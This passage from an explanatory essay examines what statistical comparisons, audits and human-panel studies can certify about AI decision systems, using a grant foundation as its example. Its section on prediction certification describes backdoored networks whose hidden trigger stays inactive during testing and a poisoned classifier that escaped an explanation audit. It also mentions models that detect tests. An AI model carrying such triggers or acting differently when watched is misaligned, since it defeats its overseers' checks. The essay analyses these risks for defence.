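With that requirement, the theorem shows that an honest prover can win if a claim is true and the prover can find a stable argument for it. If the claim is false, an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can stop the prover from winning. Both results assume that people judge the final small questions correctly and that training produces players this good, which a theorem about the rules of a game can't establish. The theorem also doesn't establish how many true claims have stable arguments. An honest prover may lose when defending a true claim without one, so people will probably reject some correct answers.

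### Which questions have checkable answers

Answers are easiest to check when success is precisely defined and a short piece of evidence can show that the answer meets the definition. Examples include a budget total, a greatest common divisor and a theorem in Lean. The check doesn't depend on how hard the answer was to find or how strange the process that found it was.

For many yes-or-no questions, only one answer comes with evidence that can be checked. If an applicant has hidden a debt, a network can prove it by producing the loan agreement, but no document proves that an applicant has no debts. Claims that no better solution exists often lack such evidence too, although mathematicians have found short certificates for some important cases. In linear programming, which can be used to find the cheapest way to deliver vaccines under fixed limits, the solver can output a set of prices that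 anyone can use to confirm that no cheaper plan is possible.

Formal proof and debate suit different kinds of argument. A Lean proof can rely on a million steps all being right, because the kernel checks each one with almost no chance of error. In a debate about human judgements, every step has some chance of error, so the argument needs to hold even if a few steps are wrong. The foundation might use debate to estimate how many people a project would benefit, where past trials, local health records and the opinions of several doctors are all relevant evidence.

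A philosophical argument, like a mathematical proof, often fails if any one of its premises is false. The case for giving insects moral weight, for example, may depend on a chain of premises about pain, consciousness and what matters. But no proof assistant's kernel can check these premises, and people disagree about them even when the question is small. Some philosophical conclusions rest instead on many independent considerations, and debate may help with those. It would then certify the conclusion that people's combined judgements support, so someone who thinks nearly everyone is wrong about insects would have no reason to accept the result.

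## Statistical theory: what comparing outcomes can certify

No program can check whether a film festival counts as public health, so for questions like that the foundation has to go back to its expert panel. According to the opaque-parts claim, the only thing anyone can certify about a network's reasoning is how closely its verdicts match such a panel's. We can use statistical theory to work out precisely what a close match would guarantee, and roughly how many verdicts the foundation would have to collect to establish one.

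### What a small distance guarantees

Let P be the network's outcome distribution and H the panel's. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the two on any event, so if it is at most e, then for every event A

P(A) ≤ H(A) + e

Suppose the panel would fund a certain fraudulent project in 2% of its runs, and the network is within 0.01 of the panel. The network then funds the project with probability at most 3%. For every other event, too, the network's probability is within 0.01 of the panel's. This kind of certificate is attractive because it covers even events that nobody thought of in advance. The foundation, its donors and an applicant may disagree about which decisions are bad, and each can use their own A in the formula. If a bad decision costs at most $5 million, the certificate also limits the network's expected loss on the case to at most $50,000 more than the panel's.

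We can find the distance without checking every event by adding up the differences in probability over the outcomes that are more probable under P than under H. For example, suppose the panel refuses a project with probability 0.5, funds part of it with probability 0.3 and funds all of it with probability 0.2, while the network's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Only full funding is more probable under the network, so the distance is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

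The certificate limits only the average distance across a whole domain. If a network matched the panel exactly on 99% of applications and did the opposite on the remaining 1%, which might be every application from one small country, the average distance would still be no more than 0.01.

### Rare disasters

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose the panel would make some disastrous decision once in 10,000 runs, and the network is again within 0.01 of the panel. The bound then allows the network a rate of

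0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101

which is 101 times the panel's. A network can really get this close to the bound. If it behaves exactly like the panel 99% of the time and makes the disastrous decision the other 1%, its distance from the panel is just under 0.01 and its disaster rate is about 101 times as high. To guarantee that disasters are at most twice as common, the foundation would need a distance of 0.0001 or less.

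It could instead ignore the rest of the distribution and count disasters. If the network fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through N independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that N clean trials leave plausible:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

This works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it gives the foundation's 1% limit from 300 clean tests.

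To rule out a failure rate above the panel's 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the foundation needs 30,000 trials without a failure. But a network as safe as the panel would fail three times on average in 30,000 trials, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 trials. The foundation could allow a few failures if it ran more trials (a single failure raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N), but this doesn't help a network only as safe as the panel, because any test that rules out higher rates with 95% confidence will reject such a network at least 95% of the time.

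The rule also assumes that somebody recognises each failure. If a bad grant looks fine for five years, a clean record from last spring is very weak evidence that the grants were good.

### How many verdicts a comparison takes

For the full guarantee, the foundation has to compare the two distributions and not just count one kind of failure. Suppose a verdict can be any of 1,000 combinations of amount, duration and conditions, and the foundation runs both the panel and the network many times on the same application. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell two identical distributions over n outcomes from two that are at least e apart. The number from each distribution is on the order of

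max(n^(2/3)/e^(4/3), n^(1/2)/e²)

The distance here is the sum of all the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, but this changes only the constant omitted from the formula. With n = 1,000 and e = 0.1, the first term is about 2,150 and the second about 3,160. Ignoring constants, the foundation therefore needs roughly 3,200 verdicts from the panel and as many from the network.

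The test itself is simple. Let X be the number of times a particular verdict turns up among the panel's samples, and Y the number of times it turns up among the network's. For each verdict that occurs at all, the tester calculates

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

and declares the distributions different if the total is large. A verdict that turns up only once contributes nothing. One that turns up twice contributes 1 if both came from the same source, and −1 if one came from each. Only repeats carry information, and with 1,000 possible verdicts it takes a while to collect enough of them. Even so, this is far cheaper than estimating each distribution separately, which takes on the order of n/e², or 100,000 samples.

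Now suppose the group is ten people who deliberate for a year, the kind of group people propose for hard moral questions. Each verdict takes ten person-years, so 3,200 verdicts take 32,000 person-years. At $100,000 per person-year, that costs $3.2 billion for a single question. The runs must also be independent, so the same ten people can't deliberate again unless they forget the first time.

The network can easily be run millions of times, but in the worst case even complete knowledge of its distribution would hardly reduce the number of verdicts needed from the panel. Chan and colleagues point out that the second term in the formula remains even if the tester already knows that one of the distributions gives every outcome the same probability. That term is the larger one here.

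A simpler question requires fewer runs. If the only possible verdicts are yes and no, about 100 runs are enough to estimate the panel's probability of saying yes to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Those runs would still take a thousand person-years. In the 1,000-verdict example, the basic test may be wrong a third of the time, but reducing that to one time in a thousand takes only about 2.3 times as many samples, according to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020).

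No trained network will match a panel exactly, so the foundation wants to accept a network that is close and reject one that is far away. This is harder than telling "identical" from "far". For a fixed e, it takes on the order of n/log n samples instead of n^(2/3). With a million possible verdicts, that is about 72,000 samples instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants.

All of these figures apply only if the group exists. Nobody can sample an imagined group, so the foundation would have to sample real people and also assume that they resemble the idealised ones.

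### One verdict per case

Most of the effort goes into asking the panel the same question repeatedly. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, which concerns predictions about events that happen only once. A hospital program may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, but nobody can rerun those years to check whether 70% was right. Dwork and colleagues instead ask whether anyone could tell the real outcomes from outcomes generated with the program's probabilities.

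With the panel in the place of nature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick an application i at random. The panel considers it once and gives a verdict v.
2. The network states a probability of funding. Toss a coin weighted to that probability to get a simulated verdict w.
3. Give a test D either (i, v) or (i, w). It outputs 1 or 0.

The network passes if, for every test D in some chosen class,

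|Pr[D(i, v) = 1] − Pr[D(i, w) = 1]| ≤ e

For example, D might output 1 if the project is in a small country and the verdict is to fund it. The network passes this test if it funds about as many small-country projects as the panel does.

This saves a lot of work. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,100 panel verdicts are enough to check a thousand such tests to within 0.05 each, with 95% confidence overall, as long as the foundation chose the tests in advance and has plenty of other applications to run the network on. With the year-long panel, that would take 21,000 person-years, which is still absurd but covers a whole domain, whereas 32,000 person-years covered one question. If the panel takes an hour per application, an ordinary foundation could probably afford it.

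Dwork and colleagues also show how to build a predictor that passes the tests. They start with any predictor, find a test it fails, and adjust its probabilities in the direction that test indicates, repeating this until it passes them all. Each correction reduces the average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, by at least e². That error can't start above 1, so with e = 0.05 the process ends after at most 400 corrections.

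Passing every test does not show that the network is within a small total variation distance of the panel. Suppose the panel always funds half of all applications and always refuses the other half, for reasons that no test in the class can detect. A network that gives every application a probability of 0.5 will pass every test. But the panel's probability for each application is 0 or 1, so the network is always at distance 0.5 from it. Dwork and colleagues describe their own results as showing that one can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will reveal. This may be good enough for the foundation, since nobody with the same tests could do better. But an applicant whom the panel would certainly have funded now has only a 0.5 chance of a grant, and audits of this kind cannot detect her loss.

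### What the auditor is allowed to see

How much passing is worth also depends on what the tests have to work with. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the survival program, and give it four levels of access:

- No access. The board sees patients' files with real or simulated outcomes, but not the program's predictions.
- Sample access. It also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample.
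- Oracle access. It can run the program on any patient it likes, including invented ones.
- Code access. It can read the program itself.

The board can detect errors at the second level that it can't detect at the first. Suppose the network gives half of the small-country projects a 70% chance of funding and the other half 30%, but the true chances are the reverse, and no test of the projects' text can tell the halves apart. Without access to the predictions, the board sees only that the average is right. With sample access, it can pick out the projects that the network rated at 70% and see that the panel funded only 30% of them.

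Oracle access, which lets the board query the program, makes the audit stronger still. Suppose some cases pose moderately hard problems, and others pose harder problems that someone could solve with the answers to many of the moderately hard ones. The board can then use the program's answers to the moderately hard problems to check its answers to the harder ones, even if the board cannot solve either kind on its own. By repeating this step with harder and harder problems, Dwork and colleagues proved that a predictor must sometimes do enormous computations to pass quick tests, assuming that a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it seems. At the first two levels, a predictor only modestly larger than the tests is enough to pass them.

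They take this as a scientific argument that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the program. The proof relies on contrived problems, so it shows that queries can matter but not how much they would reveal about a real risk score. Still, it takes little effort to let an auditor change the country on an application and see whether the result changes.

Even with code access, the board doesn't need white-box understanding, since it uses the code only to design better tests of the outcomes.

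### Two networks that pass the same tests

Sampled outcomes can't say anything about situations that never come up in the sample. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turned this into what they call a separation theorem. The proof is short. Take a feature v that is zero in every case that can occur during certification. For the foundation, v could be 1 if an application contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. One network scores applications by s(x) and ignores the phrase. A second network is the same except for an extra weight W on it:

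s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x)

During certification v(x) is always 0, so the two networks give every application the same score. No statistic computed from the certification data, including accuracy, calibration and distance from the panel, can therefore tell them apart. If a later application contains the phrase, the second network adds W to the score and funds the project. Shakhovska and colleagues built two such models in a synthetic example. The models never differed during certification, but the compromised one's accuracy fell from 82% to 41% when the hidden feature became active.

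The feature doesn't even need to be completely absent. A second theorem shows that if it is merely very rare or very faint, the certification results differ, but only slightly. (A particularly worrying example of v is any sign that the system is in real use, for models that can recognise a test.)

The theorem covers certificates based on inputs, correct answers and outputs drawn as they were at certification. Shakhovska and colleagues say it does not cover monitors that watch a system in use or tools that read a model's gradients or activations. But they also conclude that finding such a flaw before deployment requires access to the model's internals, so nobody can certify a closed commercial model against it from outside. The proof does not establish this, because a tester who can choose her own inputs is not limited to the certification data. If she submits one application containing the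 phrase, she will see the score jump without needing access to the model's internals.

She would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a flaw that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. So in practice, Shakhovska and colleagues are right to worry about models that outsiders can only query.

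Looking inside a model can also fail to reveal a planted trigger, as their experiments show. They trained a small language model to predict which posts on Telegram war-reporting channels would be widely forwarded, and added a trigger phrase to some of the training posts. When a fifth of the training posts in one class contained the trigger, it made the model misclassify posts 99% of the time, while results on clean data stayed about the same. An audit of which words influenced the model's predictions missed the trigger because the auditors ran it on clean posts, which didn't contain the phrase.

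The audit did better on a simpler model, a linear classifier whose weights anyone can read. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy on data that contained the planted cue rose from 73% to 89%, so the model seemed to be improving. The measured drift in its explanations also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18. That increase is a real signal, but it stayed below the limit of 0.20 that Shakhovska and colleagues set for their certificate. An auditor who applied that limit would have passed a model that the attacker could fool 88% of the time.

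### Errors that build up

In all these examples, the program makes one decision and stops. If it runs a vaccination campaign day by day, its earlier actions affect what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that this violates the common assumption in statistical learning that cases are independent draws from one distribution. A program trained to imitate good managers has learned from the situations they get into. Once it makes a mistake, it may face situations that none of them ever faced.

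Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that, as long as the program is in the sort of situation the manager would be in, it departs from her choice with probability at most e each day. In the worst case, every day from the first departure onwards goes wrong. A departure on the first of T days then spoils T days, one on the second day spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of bad days is at most

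e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 bad days, compared with an expected 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own day. A certificate that looks excellent for single decisions may therefore guarantee little about a campaign.

This is a worst case, and a program that can recover from mistakes will do much better. Ross and Bagnell suggest training over several rounds, gradually shifting control from the expert to the learner, so that the learner also practises dealing with the consequences of its own actions. They report that this improved performance in a kart-racing game and in Mario Bros.

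Comparing whole campaigns would avoid the problem, but it would take far too many samples. If the distribution of complete histories is within e of the manager's, the probability of any bad event in the campaign is at most e higher, however long the campaign lasts. But a campaign with only 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, and with e = 0.1, the formula of Chan and colleagues gives more than 10²¹ samples. Realistically, one could compare only a few features of each campaign, such as how many people got the vaccine and what it cost.

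### When outcomes are enough

Apart from the difficulty of collecting evidence, there is the question of whether a good record should settle the matter at all. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (Rodu and Baiocchi, 2020) uses the term "outcome reasoning" for judging an algorithm only by how its predictions turn out. Its most common form is the public competition, where entrants work on the same data and are ranked by an agreed score on a hidden test set. The alternative is model reasoning, in which people check whether the algorithm's workings agree with what they know. For example, a formula that predicts weight should normally give a higher figure for a taller person.

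Winning a competition shows that an algorithm did better than its rivals on those data. According to Rodu and Baiocchi, it gives no principled reason to expect the same in the real world. They think people can rely on outcome reasoning after deployment if the problem meets four conditions:

- Measurement. People can compare the predictions with what actually happens in new cases.
- Adaptability. They can correct the algorithm quickly enough for the correction to be useful.
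- Resilience. They can tolerate the errors that accumulate in the meantime.
- Agnosis. They can accept an algorithm that may work in ways that conflict with their beliefs.

If even one condition fails, Rodu and Baiocchi say, the algorithm needs model reasoning to justify it. Recommending products to shoppers generally meets all four conditions, but predicting which defendants will reoffend fails at least three. If a court jails everyone above a certain score, it never finds out which of them would not have reoffended. People should not tolerate wrongful imprisonment while the algorithm improves. The court also owes the defendant a reason, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't supply one. Rodu and Baiocchi add that even a flawless predictor might reach its predictions by morally repugnant means.

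A problem can also meet the conditions for one person but not for another. An administrator who uses an algorithm to sort patients with mild symptoms sees thousands of results and can adjust the algorithm, but each patient gets a single prediction and won't benefit from corrections made after it.

If the foundation wants to know how well projects would have turned out, it has the same measurement problem as the court, because most projects it refuses never happen. It could fund a small random share of the applications that the network rejects. Rodu and Baiocchi describe a similar solution for online advertising, where the algorithm gives every advert some chance of appearing to each visitor. If the foundation only wants the network to match its panel, it can measure that at any time by asking the panel. But newcomers may still object to the network's reasons, and a close match with the panel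 doesn't resolve that objection.

Computational reliabilists would accept less. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes their view, it is enough for results to be trustworthy most of the time. That seems reasonable for predicting the price of wine, but less convincing when the main worry is a disaster that happens once in 10,000 decisions, because a system can be right most of the time and still cause far too many disasters.

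In practice, the conditions can be met to different degrees. Rodu and Baiocchi illustrate this with a Pew Research Center study of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress. The researchers labelled about 500 posts by hand according to whether they discussed sexual assault, trained a classifier on those, and spot-checked a few of the labels it gave to other posts. Strictly speaking, this fails the measurement condition, because the purpose of the classifier was to avoid reading all the posts. Rodu and Baiocchi consider it acceptable because mistakes would do little harm, but say they would want more checking if the study could redirect millions of dollars. By the same reasoning, the foundation could have its panel spot-check applications for small grants and read every application for a large one.

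## Experiments that compare AI answers with those of human groups

The foundation has to pay its panel for every verdict it compares with the network's. Researchers have found a much cheaper source of human answers in surveys that thousands of people have already completed. Putting the same questions to a language model costs almost nothing.

### Matching the answers to a survey

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test made from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and religion. It compared the probability that each of nine models gave to each option with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

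They decided against total variation distance because the options usually have an order. Suppose everyone in a poll answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" are both at distance 1 from the public, although the first is obviously closer. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance W, which also counts how far along the scale the probability would have to move. With N options, their alignment score is

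1 − W/(N − 1)

On a question with four options, the "fair amount" model scores 2/3 and the "not at all" model scores 0.

All nine models represented the public less well than any of the 60 groups did. Most of them agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of some group helped only a little. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback typically assigned more than 99% probability to a single option.

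Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the results of such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers obtain the distribution of answers from the model. They told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to flip it. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" were often far from the figure in the prompt, but the models came much closer when they wrote down the percentage or a sequence of 30 flips.

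The same thing happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues tested five models on two sets of survey questions and on a new survey about which books people would like to read. Anthropic's Opus did best, with a mean total variation distance of 0.226 when it stated percentages. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363. When Opus wrote out 30 sample answers instead, its distance rose to 0.325, though even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be about 0.115 away from it. GPT-4's raw probabilities scored 0.550, considerably worse than equal probabilities.

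This gap matters for a certificate because the foundation's network might output the correct figure of 70% for how often the panel would fund a project, yet fund it 99% of the time when making the decision itself. A test of the network's percentages would not cover those decisions, unless the foundation made each decision by a random draw using those percentages.

The broadest comparison so far is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries, and tested 45 models. If P is the model's distribution, H the people's and U the equal guess, the score is

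S = 100 × (1 − d(P, H)/d(U, H))

where d is total variation distance. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives. The equal guess is 0.3 away from them, and a model that says 90% is 0.1 away, so it scores 67. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average of d(U, H) over a dataset, since people sometimes really do split equally.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models date from early 2025 or before, and larger ones tended to score higher, so current models may well do better. The models matched people's stated opinions fairly well but were worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, even the best models often did worse than the equal guess. When the prompt specified how religious the respondents were, scores fell by about 10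 points, compared with about 1 point when it specified their gender.

### Results from 2026

The more recent *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a closer match to the public's overall answers in some tests, but the models were poor at predicting what any particular person would say. It used two long-running surveys, the General Social Survey in the United States and the international World Values Survey, and measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On the American survey, models that stated a distribution had a divergence of 0.011 to 0.023 from the public, which the paper calls essentially the human distribution. Models that gave single answers had a divergence of 0.056 to 0.090, and on the international survey the difference was much larger.

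But this measure makes moderate differences look tiny. A group that splits 50–50 and one that splits 65–35 have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only about 0.012 (0.017 with logarithms in base 2), while their total variation distance is 0.15. That difference in the chance of a grant would matter to an applicant. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) encountered a similar problem when it compared models with human security experts. The models seemed close to the experts by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but consistently less close by a score based on the chi-square statistic.

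Models' training data may also include the published results of famous surveys. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reduced this risk by using unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models reproduced broad patterns reasonably well, such as how purchases changed with the conditions of the experiment. But for the number of packets people bought, no model did better than a baseline that ignored the conditions and always predicted the overall human distribution. This kind of failure doesn't show up in averages. If half the shoppers buy four packets and half buy none, a model in which everyone buys two gets the average right.

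Some errors can be found without any human answers to compare with. In a survey of equal numbers of women and men, if 60% of the women and 40% of the men support a policy, then 50% of all respondents must support it. A model that answers separately for women, for men and for everyone can give figures that don't add up this way. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found this kind of inconsistency in simulated surveys, along with a strong tendency for minority views to disappear.

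### Post-training and the spread of answers

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then training it on judgements of which answers people prefer. Post-training could plausibly narrow the range of its answers, because a model rewarded for preferred answers does best by giving the preferred one every time. When it was learning to predict text, the model had to cover the whole range of what people write, because it was penalised heavily for giving very little probability to something they do write.

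Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score for matching human answers by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and post-training made the match worse once the normalised entropy of people's answers passed about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76–24 on a yes-or-no question.

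This comparison has a weakness, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. Other studies have found narrowing in the text that models write. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had base and post-trained versions of the same models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". The post-trained versions' stories were much less varied, even with prompts designed to encourage variety.

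It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage depends on the model. A model that reasons before answering had lost its variety by the end of fine-tuning on examples, while a related model kept some until preference training removed it. According to the paper, a measure of variety also can't identify which perspectives are missing. A model could give many different answers and still leave out an entire point of view.

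Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. It kept its base model's ability to match people on divisive questions, so narrowing may be avoidable. But it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version of the same base model.

### When a model may replace a judge

Often nobody needs the full spread of opinion. The foundation might just want to know whether its network could do the job of one of its experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding this:

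1. Leave out one expert. On each application, check how well she agrees with the remaining experts, and how well the model agrees with them.
2. Let ρ(model) be the share of applications on which the model agrees with them at least as well as she does, and ρ(expert) the share on which she agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose a margin ε to reflect how much cheaper the model is. The model beats her if ρ(model) is greater than ρ(expert) − ε by more than chance would explain.
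4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each vote to fund or refuse 100 applications. On 12 of these, all three agree and the model disagrees, which counts in favour of whichever expert is left out. If two experts outvote the third and the model sides with the majority, that counts for the model against the outvoted expert. This happens 6 times with Ana, 2 times with Ben and 16 times with Carla. Everything else is a tie. The test statistic is

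t = (ρ(expert) − ρ(model) − ε) / (s/√100)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences on single applications. The model beats an expert if t is far enough below zero.

| Expert left out | ρ(model) | ρ(expert) | t with ε = 0.2 | t with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.88 | 0.94 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Ben | 0.88 | 0.98 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Carla | 0.88 | 0.84 | −4.5 | −2.6 |

The model beats all three experts and passes with a margin of 0.2, but beats only Carla and fails with a margin of 0.1. The 0.2 margin is the one for experts, so a model can disagree with a unanimous panel on 12% of applications and still qualify to replace its members. That seems generous, and anyone who relies on such a result should check which margin was used.

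Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, the best possible model under their test always gives the majority answer, even when the group splits 70–30. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model gives each answer as often as the people it replaces do.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some way of prompting it. Success depended on details of the task. For example, all the models tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

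*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cases where different people judged different items. It replaces one human answer per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls too far. By default, with panels of three, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the experts' agreement score is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed panel must score above 0.56 by a statistically significant margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

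Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people's agreement score is at least 0.2, because below that people share hardly any judgement to preserve. This threshold probably excludes many philosophical questions. They also note that a model can pass without representing a smaller group among the judges.

### Imitating philosophers

The closest test on philosophy compared a model with a single philosopher, Daniel Dennett. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on Dennett's writings and put ten philosophical questions to both him and the model. It then asked people to pick out his answer from a set of five answers, four of which the model had written.

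Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. The researchers had expected them to reach 80%, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%, while ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts' most popular choice was an answer written by the model.

These figures imply a minimum distance between Dennett's answers and the model's. If the model had written all five answers, nobody could pick out one designated in advance more than 20% of the time. Replacing that answer with one of Dennett's can raise the success rate by no more than the total variation distance between his answers and the model's. The experts' 51% therefore implies an average distance of at least 0.31, although this estimate is very rough because there were only ten questions. The study can't set a maximum in the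 same way, because a better judge might notice differences that these experts missed. The ordinary participants' results alone would have suggested almost no difference.

A current model would presumably do much better than GPT-3. But if readers couldn't tell its answers from Dennett's, that would show only that it sounds like him, which it could do without following an argument the way he would.

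*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared AI-simulated respondents with more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science. Both groups rated statements about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. Their average ratings were close, but individuals matched their simulated counterparts only to a limited extent. The prompts for the simulated philosophers included the real philosophers' stated views, so some resemblance is unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges.

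The researchers also averaged each respondent's ratings of the realist statements. The simulated scores roughly followed a bell curve, while people's scores were spread almost evenly. The simulation therefore had more moderates and fewer respondents with strong views, so it seems to have understated a real philosophical dispute.

### Whether another group would agree

All these studies take the human answers as given, but a group whose members influence one another might have reached a different result. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. *Of Songs and Men*, a later paper that models the results, gives the number of songs as 48. Some participants chose without knowing what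 others had downloaded. The experimenters divided the rest at random among separate "worlds", eight in each version of the experiment. Every world started in the same state and showed its participants its own download counts.

The worlds ended up with different charts, though the charts should have been similar if only the quality of the songs mattered. The stronger the social influence, the more unequal and unpredictable success became. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th when people chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

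The effect depends on the setting. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) found something similar with AI-generated pictures, but mentions another experiment, in a supervised computer laboratory, that found no effect of social influence. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows mathematically that if a site lists songs in order of quality, the best one almost surely takes the whole market eventually, with little unpredictability along the way. So a good procedure can make a group's outcome much more stable. But ranking philosophical arguments by quality would require first settling much of what the group is supposed to decide.

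People who download songs don't argue with each other about them, so mock juries are a better comparison. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries, many of which considered the same cases. The damages that juries awarded after deliberating were even more erratic than the amounts individual jurors had proposed beforehand, and they were usually higher than the jury's own median proposal.

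Who is in the group also matters. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. People's views became more extreme and more alike within almost every group, and the gap between the two cities grew.

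Surveys of individuals are therefore weak evidence of what a group would decide. Suppose 70% of the experts who might serve on a panel favour a project. A panel of nine who vote independently will fund it about 90% of the time, so a program that matches the individual experts is at distance 0.2 from the panel. If the nine talk before voting, the distance could be larger or smaller, and measuring it would require repeated runs with real panels.

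### From actual people to an idealised group

The experiments above measure agreement with actual people, most of whom answered quickly and alone. Let H* be the outcome distribution of an idealised group. Then

d(P, H*) ≤ d(P, H) + d(H, H*)

These studies estimate the first term on the right. The second term is the amount by which people's answers would change under better conditions, which nobody has measured. A good match with actual people implies a good match with the idealised group only if we assume that this change would be small. That is reasonable for questions such as whether a budget is realistic. But people propose idealised groups mainly for questions on which they expect reflection to change minds, and on those questions a close match with actual people suggests a poor match with the idealised group. For example, suppose 30% of actual people would give insects moral weight and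 an idealised group would do so with probability 90%. A model within 0.05 of the figure for actual people would then be at least 0.55 away from the figure for the idealised group.

One could instead assume that a model's answers would change along with people's as conditions improved. Researchers can test part of this assumption by checking whether a model predicts how people's views shift after a weekend of reading and discussion. They would still have to extrapolate from a weekend to the centuries of reflection that some proposals imagine.

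Existing findings suggest that such results would be hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SimBench fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, when the model had extra time to reason. In the noodle study, prompting models to reason explicitly made them match shoppers steadily less well. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes models too rational to resemble people who rely on rules of thumb. But an idealised group would also reason at length, so a model that moves away from survey respondents may be getting closer to that group or may be making errors of its own, and the survey answers can't show which.

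## Experiments with reasoning split into readable steps

Reading a system's reasoning might settle questions that its final answers leave open. If a model writes out its steps from question to answer, or a program divides the question among several networks, people can look for the step that went wrong. The transparent-parts claim doesn't cover these systems, because learned components carry out the steps. According to the opaque-parts claim, the readable structure adds nothing that anyone could certify.

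### Twenty learned steps

Suppose the foundation replaces its three sub-questions with 20 narrower ones, such as whether the applicant has named a local partner. A network answers each of them, and a written rule combines the answers. Each answer is wrong for 1% of applications. If the rule is sound, the program can reach a wrong decision only when at least one answer is wrong, and the chance of that is at most

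20 × 0.01 = 20%

This holds however the errors are related. The worst case occurs when no application ever contains two errors. If the errors are independent, some applications contain several, and the chance of at least one is slightly lower:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

If all 20 answers always go wrong on the same applications, the figure is only 1%.

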